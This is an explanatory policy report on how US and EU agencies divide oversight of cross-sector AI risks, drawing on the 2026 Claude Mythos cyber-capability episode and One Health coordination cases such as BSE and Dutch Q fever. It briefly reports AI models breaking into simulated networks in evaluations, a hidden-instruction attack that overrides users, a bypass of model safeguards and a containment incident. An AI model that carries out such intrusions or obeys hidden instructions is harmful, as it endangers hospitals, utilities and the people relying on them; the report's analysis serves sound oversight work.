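# Governing AI Risks That Cross Sectors: What One Health Coordination Shows

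## AI risks that cross sectors, and what One Health is

A cross-sector AI risk is a possible harm from an AI system that falls within the responsibilities of two or more government agencies in different sectors, such as health, finance, energy or national security. Governments mostly divide their work by sector, so such a risk falls to several agencies at once, each with its own laws, budget and contacts in industry. One Health is coordinated work by human, animal and environmental health bodies on problems that link all three, especially diseases that pass between animals and people. Its practitioners have spent about two decades trying to get separate agencies to act together, and some public health researchers now propose it as an approach to governing AI.

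### One model and many agencies

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company itself, mostly large technology and security firms, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The named partners include a bank, JPMorganChase, but no hospital or utility.

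Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes its own trials in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In expert-level exercises, where a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden marker, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed a second simulation that centres on industrial control equipment, but Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

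The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence of a danger to small, badly defended systems, but weaker evidence of a danger to a large bank. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes small and rural healthcare organisations as among the country's most vulnerable critical infrastructure operators.

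The ability concerned so many sectors because they all run on the same software. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in a browser exposes the banks, clinics and waterworks that use it.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that their stability matters to the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the system as a whole. The Bank of Canada met with major Canadian lenders the same week, and the Bank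 of England planned a similar meeting.

Two weeks after the model was announced, Axios (2026), in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reportedly been testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had received a briefing from Anthropic but did not have the model. Axios could not establish why, though it noted that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. The NSA was using the model even though its parent department had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a supply-chain risk. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, described the military as widening its use of the company's tools while arguing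 in court that the tools threatened national security. By June, Defense One (2026) cited reports that CISA would soon get access.

Officials also approached the electricity industry. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that officials had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy sector.

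Hospitals were less involved. The chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida complained to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, that healthcare appeared to be absent from the partner list. On 12 May Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, published a warning, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), which predicted that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the Sector Risk Management Agency for health, which means it helps the sector prepare for threats. Its preparedness office, ASPR, coordinates this work. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) refers hospitals to two guides on AI and cybersecurity that an industry council issued that year.

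On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it conceded that power, water and healthcare "weren't well represented" in the first group. The federal programme of free help for rural hospitals that Geller reported came in late October, more than six months after the bankers' meeting. These dates suggest which sector had direct access to senior officials, but they alone do not prove neglect, because a briefing is much quicker to arrange than a support programme.

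In June, the US government used a different set of powers, export controls, to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A control meant to keep technology from foreigners therefore also cut off domestic customers, regardless of sector. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

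Dangerous biology raises the same difficulty. A model that helps a laboratory plan legitimate work on a pathogen might also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Health departments would have to treat the victims, agriculture departments are responsible for livestock diseases, and police and intelligence services look for people who intend harm. A health department can estimate how bad an outbreak would be but has no means of knowing who is trying to cause one, and an intelligence service has the opposite problem. Neither can easily tell how much a given model adds to what a novice could do without it. Judging that takes AI specialists and probably the developer's help.

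### Mandates, overlaps and gaps

A *mandate* is the set of tasks and legal powers that an agency has. HHS has a mandate to help hospitals manage threats, and the Federal Reserve has one to supervise banks. An agency can have a mandate without the staff to carry it out. On 3 June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter to Bessent complaining that the government had slashed the number of bank examiners and was also curtailing the supervisory authority they use against unsafe cyber practices. Curtailing that authority changes the mandate, while cutting examiners leaves it intact on paper.

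The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard definitions for situations in which several agencies work in one field. They appear in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), its guide for analysts and policymakers.

*Fragmentation* exists when two or more federal agencies, or two or more organisations inside one agency, work in "the same broad area of national need" and could deliver their service better. Efforts to protect the country from AI-assisted hacking met both conditions in April 2026. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Commerce Department, the NSA and CISA all had some part in the work, and there was room to improve it because the NSA had the model while the agency that banks and power companies look to for advice did not. In 2019 GAO also found that the federal agencies coordinating research on synthetic biology,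 the engineering of living things, could better manage fragmentation by agreeing on who does what.

In GAO's sense, *overlap* means that several agencies or programmes have similar goals, carry out similar activities to achieve them, or serve similar beneficiaries. In April, for example, the Treasury and the national cyber director, a White House official, were both negotiating with Anthropic for access to the same model. *Mandate overlap* is narrower and means that two or more agencies have legal authority over the same risk or activity. Two offices can run similar programmes while only one of them has the power to give a company an order, and a dispute between them will go very differently from a dispute between two regulators.

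*Duplication* is the extreme case, in which two or more agencies carry out the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. There is little public evidence of it in the Mythos case. Commerce was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it, but Axios could not learn what the NSA was using it for, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two agencies did the same work. Duplication is more likely in the search for software flaws, where many organisations may scan the same shared code and report the same bug to the same overworked volunteer. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, includes a clearinghouse to coordinate such scanning.

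A *mandate gap*, the reverse of overlap, occurs when no agency has authority over a risk or each agency assumes that another has it. The choice of who should get the model first is a better candidate for such a gap than health, which was plainly HHS's job. Anthropic drew up the list after discussions with US officials. In Bloomberg's account, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of the company "agreeing to hold back the public release", which suggests that the government either could not order this or preferred not to. The June directive complicates this reading because it used export law to block access, so the government did have some legal power. But a power to keep a model away from foreigners does not help an official who wants a rural hospital to have it sooner.

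An arrangement that fits one of GAO's three terms may be good or bad. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats the earlier guide's point that it may be appropriate for several agencies to work in the same field when a problem is complex or very large. The harm comes when nobody manages how they share the work. One of the report's examples lies entirely within HHS, which runs one programme to prepare state and local health departments for emergencies and another to prepare hospitals and the health systems around them. Formal mechanisms to coordinate the two existed before 2020, but by February 2026 GAO could find none. Having both programmes in one department had not been enough to keep them coordinated, so creating a single AI agency might not be enough to cure fragmentation either.

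### What One Health is

The most widely used definition comes from the One Health High-Level Expert Panel, which advises the international agencies in the field. The panel describes One Health as a way of joining up work across sectors to find the best lasting balance between human health, animal health and the condition of ecosystems. This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything, so the practice is easier to understand from the problems that gave rise to it.

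The oldest of these is zoonosis, a disease that passes between animals and people. H5N1 avian influenza travels with migratory birds, devastates poultry farms and has spread to marine mammals. People who handle sick birds can also catch it. A wildlife agency may see the first deaths, a veterinary service may see the outbreak on a farm, and a hospital may see the first human patient. If the wildlife agency and the veterinary service do not share their findings, the health ministry learns about the outbreak only after people fall ill.

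Antibiotic resistance also crosses sectors, but it develops more slowly. Doctors and farmers use many of the same drugs, and bacteria that survive treatment on a farm can reach people through food, water or direct contact. Even if a health ministry persuaded every doctor to prescribe fewer antibiotics, it would still have no authority over what farmers put in animal feed.

*One Health in a Fractured World* (Standley and Sorrell) dates the term to the early years of this century. The first efforts under that name were practical attempts to contain particular outbreaks, and the institutions came later. In December 2007, with H5N1 spreading among poultry in Asia and beyond, an international conference of ministers in New Delhi urged governments to link their human and animal health systems. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the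 World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, then known as OIE) formed a partnership. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) joined in 2022 and the group became the Quadripartite, which can advise governments but not compel them.

The environment is one of the three parts of the One Health definition, but its UN body joined twelve years after the others. Standley and Sorrell see the same imbalance in daily work. Promoters in rich countries have usually focused One Health on human health, and they expect the veterinary, agricultural and environmental sectors to contribute people, knowledge and supplies without acknowledging how much less money those sectors have. The sectors also have different mandates, budgets and data systems, so coordination tends to happen case by case. Hospitals had a much shorter delay in Project Glasswing, where they waited eight weeks for their sector to be properly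 represented. In both cases, everyone agreed that the sector belonged, but it joined after better-connected sectors were already established.

### The proposal to use it for AI

In *AI Governance*, Schmit and colleagues (2024) argue for bringing One Health into AI regulation, the last of four ideas they take from public health. The first is harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure that reduces harm can be better than an ideal but impractical one. They therefore conclude that governments should start with "soft law", often voluntary standards that regulators can revise quickly, because statutes will fall behind the technology. They add that public health knowledge about the social causes of illness can help weigh an AI system's benefits against its harms, and that public health ethics has long dealt with conflicts between individual and collective interests.

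Schmit and colleagues discuss One Health in a single paragraph and make two claims that matter here. The first is that sector-specific AI rules could obstruct joint work. Doctors, vets and farmers must combine their information to fight antibiotic resistance or track an infectious disease. If the health and agriculture regulators write different rules for AI systems and their data, a tool that needs data from both sectors may satisfy neither set of rules. The second claim is that rules which ignore these connections may not last, since governments will have to revise them once the side effects appear.

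The claim is plausible, but it is about protecting One Health from badly designed AI rules. Concluding that One Health's committees and procedures are a good model for the agencies that oversee AI would require a separate argument.

The other claim, that a use of AI that looks low-risk in one setting can be high-risk in another, carries over more directly. Schmit and colleagues give no worked example, but the Mythos case provides one. Suppose a software company uses an AI model to find a flaw in its product, then publishes a fix. Customers who can install the fix the same day benefit almost entirely. But hospital technology chiefs told Becker's Hospital Review that they must keep clinical systems running, that upgrades take them longer, and that some of their older equipment will never receive a fix. Attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw in hospital systems that are still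 unpatched. An agency that knew only the software industry would readily approve of the practice because it works well there, and would miss the risk to hospitals.

Schmit and colleagues do not examine how One Health arrangements have performed. They discuss no outbreak, committee or budget, and they do not ask whether countries that adopted the approach detected diseases earlier or responded better than countries that did not. Their proposal rests on how well the idea fits the problem. It does fit, but a suitable idea can still produce a committee that changes nothing. Standley and Sorrell, who support One Health, credit the Quadripartite mainly with raising the subject's profile, winning commitments from governments and helping countries draw up plans. They say that carrying out the plans depends on national ownership and money.

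The record therefore has to be examined one device at a time. A device here is any particular means of coordination, such as a joint committee, a shared database or a rule about who must pass on a warning. The questions for each device are what it did, under what conditions it worked, and whether AI meets those conditions.

The bankers' meeting of 7 April shows how the test works. The meeting gave the heads of the largest US banks the same warning on the day of the announcement, though whether it made the banks any safer is not public. It was possible because there were only a few firms to call, supervisors already knew them well, and many of the executives happened to be in Washington for another event. Some lawyers were still bothered that it was improvised, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* uses the episode to argue for a regular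 procedure. These conditions do not hold for health. The United States has thousands of hospitals, many of them small and short of money, and no official can gather their chief executives in one room. A health department that copied the Treasury's method would reach the big hospital chains but miss the places for which the British test results are most worrying.

One Health's coordination methods need the same treatment, and two conditions will come up repeatedly. The first is access to evidence. In an outbreak, a vet and a doctor can each take samples and compare them, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is held by the company that built it. The second is time. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's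 GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, although the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

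## How authority over AI is divided among agencies today

No federal statute gives a single US agency general authority over AI models. Agencies act under laws that Congress wrote for medical devices, banks, power grids and computer crime, and each law determines whom an agency can give orders to. This is usually the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a model in a product or service. The *developer* that built the model is much harder to regulate, even though a device maker, a bank and a utility may all use the same model.

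### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A manufacturer builds it into software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke, a bank uses it to decide on loan applications, and an electricity company uses it to advise its control room operators. A criminal also signs up and uses it to break into company networks.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the scan software under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because software that diagnoses disease from medical images counts as a medical device. The manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and the FDA can order a recall if it could seriously harm patients. The agency's quality rules apply to the maker of the finished device and exempt companies that only make components. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the manufacturer is probably a component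 maker at most, so the FDA would expect the manufacturer to check the model. HHS can regulate how a developer that handles patient records for a hospital protects their privacy and security, but that power doesn't cover whether the model reads scans correctly.

For the loans, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate and entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces it against banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and regular bank supervisors enforce it against smaller banks. The bank must give the applicant its reasons even if nobody there can explain how the model produced its answer.

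Unusually, bank supervisors also have some power over banks' suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank, as if the bank were performing them itself. If a model's role in lending counts as such a service, a supervisor can examine what the developer does for banks, but not the same model's use in a hospital. The regulator of credit unions, which make many of the same loans, lacks this power.

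The control room falls under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. An industry body writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can enforce them against the grid's users, owners and operators. One standard requires utilities to manage risks from their suppliers. It does not bind the suppliers, so the developer owes the utility only what their contract requires. If the control room belonged to a water company, the Environmental Protection Agency would be responsible, and its powers too would apply to the utility.

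The Justice Department can prosecute the criminal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize AI-aided hacking under that law and the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes. These laws target the attacker, who may well live abroad. To convict the developer, prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly took part. CISA can help the victims, but its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies.

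Suppose an update leaves the model vulnerable to a known attack in which instructions hidden in a document override the user's. The FDA might receive a complaint about strange scan results, a bank examiner might notice some odd loans, and a utility might report a bad recommendation. Each agency could make the deployers it regulates stop using the model. But none of these laws would let an agency order the developer to repair the model for everyone or require the agencies to compare their reports, so each might mistake the incident for a local failure.

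The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June showed how widely customers share this dependence. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that customers learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier. She lists health systems and banks among the organisations that now build on frontier models. Her article is an opinion piece and does not count the customers who lost service.

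### The FTC's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest existing authority to act against AI developers. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so the commission can act against a developer that makes false promises about its model's safety. Banks are exempt from this part of the Act. The FTC can therefore pursue the company that built a lending model but not the bank that uses it, which is almost the reverse of a bank supervisor's position.

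The commission has mostly used its powers to collect information. In November 2023 the FTC approved a ten-year resolution that makes it easier for staff to issue compulsory demands in non-public investigations of AI products. These demands work much like subpoenas and can cover documents, information and testimony. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to order seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they reduce harm to children, what they tell users about risks, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

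The 2026 inquiries come closer to the risks that concern other agencies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had opened a consumer protection probe of both companies that summer and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

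Such demands could give the FTC evidence that no health or energy regulator can obtain. But the commission has to decide whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and a developer could describe its model honestly and still sell one that makes hospitals easier to attack.

### Upstream sources in animal and human health

One Health mostly deals with threats that have no manufacturer, though some begin with a supplier. When H5N1 turns up on a poultry farm and then in a farm worker, the two cases share a source, but a government has no company it could order to fix the virus.

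In the 1980s, British cattle caught bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") from feed that contained the remains of infected animals. Farms across the country used this kind of feed, and the disease later reached people through beef. The government banned the feed for cattle in 1988, eight years before announcing a probable link to human illness. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban still developed BSE, partly because cattle feed picked up traces of other animals' feed in the mills. The government was right to target the feed, but the ban also needed inspectors where the feed was made.

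Antibiotics are a more encouraging case. The United States has too many farms to police individually, so in 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop labelling medically important antibiotics for making livestock grow faster. All 26 companies concerned agreed, and from January 2017 farmers could no longer legally put those drugs in feed for that purpose. Sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals were about a third lower in 2017 than in 2016, though the reform also put more of the drugs under veterinary control, which probably explains part of the fall. The FDA's request was voluntary, but the agency had licensed all these drugs and could have tried to withdraw the approvals. No US agency licenses AI models, so an agency making a similar request to a developer would have less leverage.

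A developer can also act much faster than a drug company or a feed mill. It can repair or disable a model on its own servers for every customer within hours. But once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot repair, disable or recall those copies.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the nearest thing the United States has to a division of labour among agencies for frontier models. President Trump signed it on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

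Section 2 of the order covers computer defense and mostly assigns each office the systems it already looks after. The Committee on National Security Systems is responsible for systems that handle intelligence and military matters, the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) for its own, and CISA for those of civilian agencies. CISA must also help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws. The order allowed 30 days for all of this, and 60 days for the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

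Section 3, on the models themselves, gives the task jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, again with a 60-day deadline. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The text does not name a lead among the three. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the NSA as lead for testing and the Treasury as lead for a framework through which companies disclose their models.

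Under section 3(a), the three agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. Read strictly, this provision covers only setting the threshold, but Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes it to cover the designation of individual models too. The Treasury helps design the tests, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the result.

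Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

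Section 5 of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, including those of the FDA, the bank supervisors and the energy regulator. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with a designation cannot sue based on it.

The order has two omissions that matter for cross-sector risk. It never names HHS or the Department of Energy, although it mentions hospitals and utilities as recipients of help. The two departments can take part only under a phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate". The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone plan an outbreak but was poor at hacking would not qualify as covered.

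A company can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can still assess any AI model and may or may not inform the developer of the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would take time, which is a drawback because the whole review lasts 30 days at most.

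### How the government has carried it out

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards, and that the decision was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The strongest action against a developer therefore came from a department that is consulted under section 3 only through its standards institute, and it used export control law, which the order does not mention. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) had pointed out that the promise not to require licences does not cover export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

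On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had planned an open launch. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). News broke on 8 July that OpenAI had the administration's approval for a broad launch.

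*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI has not given that as its reason, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted launch "bad news", so the request did change what the company did. The legal publication Just Security had argued that a compulsory permit system would fail in court because the order invokes no statute that could support one. Both arguments can be right, since a company that expects to need the government's goodwill may follow a request that no court would enforce.

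The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios learned some of the contents from people who attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and it does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

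The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part and said that only participants would see the details. De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access to the models at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them, so a hospital that wanted to join would not know how to qualify. The framework was still secret in mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, and it was unclear whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

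The reported framework excludes open models, for which early review would be most useful because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A practical reason for the exclusion is that many open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. But the framework also excludes American developers that intend to publish their weights. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, and the reported criteria are narrow.

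On 29 September the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with industry. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presents both as evidence that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would place statutory duties on developers. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Democrat Lori Trahan is among its original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone piece of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

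The bill sorts developers by size and sets stricter requirements for the largest. Its requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state. The incident reports would matter most for the faulty update described above, because the developer would have to report a serious failure itself and officials would not need to infer it from complaints about scans, loans and switches.

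In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on keeping AI models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

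### Which sectors federal AI documents cover

U.S. federal AI documents do not treat all sectors equally. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 of them with expert opinion about which sectors AI could hurt most. The documents are laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They come from AGORA, Georgetown University's AI policy archive.

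An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on how fully it covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear description of measures or duties. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a method then used on hundreds. The expert opinion came from a separate survey of 272 specialists, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three rounds.

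| Sector | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 | 68.6% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 39.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 38.7% |

To compare the two sources, Hung and colleagues rescaled each vulnerability rating to run from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the share of documents about a risk that also mention the sector:

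divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

For example, the experts gave finance the top rating of 5 for fraud, which becomes 1 after rescaling. Only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The researchers combined each sector's results for all 24 risks into one score using a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large gaps more weight.

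A further score accounts for detail by replacing the share with the square root of share × depth. Depth is the proportion of those documents that describe measures in detail, with a minimum of 0.1. A sector with many passing mentions but no detail therefore scores low. On this score, finance and health care show the widest divergence. Health care's position is slightly less certain, because it trades places with national security when the researchers lower the minimum depth to 0.05.

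The gap is wide partly because the experts rated the risks so highly. Their median rating for finance was the maximum in 17 of the 24 risks, and a sector with that rating would show no divergence only if every document on the risk mentioned it. The gap also depends on which documents were counted. AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it, and finance and health care have many such laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the FDA's powers over medical devices do not count as coverage here, although they are the first laws a bank or a device maker would have to worry about. Hung and colleagues say that a high divergence score does not prove a sector is under-regulated.

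The measure can also mislead when a law applies to developers. A law requiring every developer to test its models against fraud would help banks, but if it didn't mention finance, it would count as another fraud document that omits finance and make the sector look more neglected. The study is better evidence of where federal officials have given AI-specific instructions than of how well anyone is protected. Its coverage also ends before Mythos and Executive Order 14409.

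### The European division

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives regulators authority over developers as well as deployers. The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office supervises them. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, supervise AI systems in particular uses. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, Article 74 normally gives this role to the national financial supervisor.

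In the earlier example, the authority for medical devices would oversee the scan software, the financial supervisor the loan decisions, and a market surveillance authority the control room. The police would still deal with the criminal. Unlike their American counterparts, all three regulators would have somewhere to take a fault in the model itself. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because the developer will not give it information about the model, Article 75 lets the authority ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

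How much the AI Office can demand depends on the model. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to document it and give the businesses that build on it the information they need, but free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Cooley's lawyers contrast such public criteria with the classified American threshold. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross the European threshold, although De Mooy notes that efficient algorithms and later fine-tuning can produce a dangerous model below any such threshold.

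Under the dates in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, the AI Office can enforce its rules well before the sector authorities can enforce most of theirs. Duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. The Omnibus moves the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

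Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating those authorities. Italy gave the main roles to two agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity, while Ireland spread the work across fifteen existing bodies, including its central bank. The Irish regulators already know their industries, but a fault that appeared in both a hospital and a bank would still go to two different regulators.

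## What happens when two agencies' mandates overlap

When two regulators investigate the same fault, they may catch each other's mistakes, or each may wait for the other to act. One Health records describe both outcomes in detail, because health ministries deal with sick people and agriculture ministries with sick animals, even when the disease is the same.

Overlapping mandates tend to delay action because the agencies protect different interests and so want different amounts of proof. When a disease spreads from farms to people, a health ministry wants to prevent illness, while an agriculture ministry must also consider farmers' livelihoods. The agency that closes a farm also risks much more from a mistake than the agency that only asks for the closure, because it has to answer to the farmer and perhaps a judge. More information could settle the disagreement, but each agency holds only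 part of it. Vets know which farms are infected, and doctors know where the patients live. The delay is worst when the agency that demands more proof also controls the data that could supply it.

### Q fever in the Netherlands, 2007–2010

The bacterium *Coxiella burnetii* causes Q fever, which people catch mostly from goats, sheep and cattle. Infected animals usually look healthy, but some miscarry. A gram of aborted placenta can contain a billion bacteria, according to an article on the Dutch epidemic in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Kahn (2011), a One Health advocate. The wind can carry the bacteria for kilometres, and inhaling about ten of them is enough to infect a person. Most infected people have no symptoms. Others get a flu-like illness or pneumonia, and in a few the infection becomes chronic and can damage the heart.

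*Q-koortsbeleid in Nederland 2005-2010*, by the Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts, is the fullest account of the government's response. The agriculture and health ministries appointed this committee of seven professors in January 2010, after parliament pressed for an inquiry, and gave it access to internal documents. The report strongly criticizes both ministries.

| Year | Reported human cases | Reported deaths | Main measures on farms |
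|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 168 | 0 | Nothing compulsory |
| 2008 | 1,000 | 1 | Mandatory reporting and manure restrictions from 12 June; voluntary vaccination from 16 October |
| 2009 | 2,354 | 6 | Mandatory hygiene rules from 2 February; mandatory vaccination on larger farms in the affected region from 20 April; milk testing from 10 October; culling from 21 December |
| 2010 (cases to 22 September) | 473 | 7 | Nationwide mandatory vaccination from 1 January; culling continued |

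Before 2007 the country had about 15 reported cases a year. Some of the later rise came from doctors testing more patients, but the committee puts the margin of error in the counts at 10 to 30%, far too small to explain a fourteenfold increase in two years. The people who died in 2010 had chronic Q fever from infections in earlier years.

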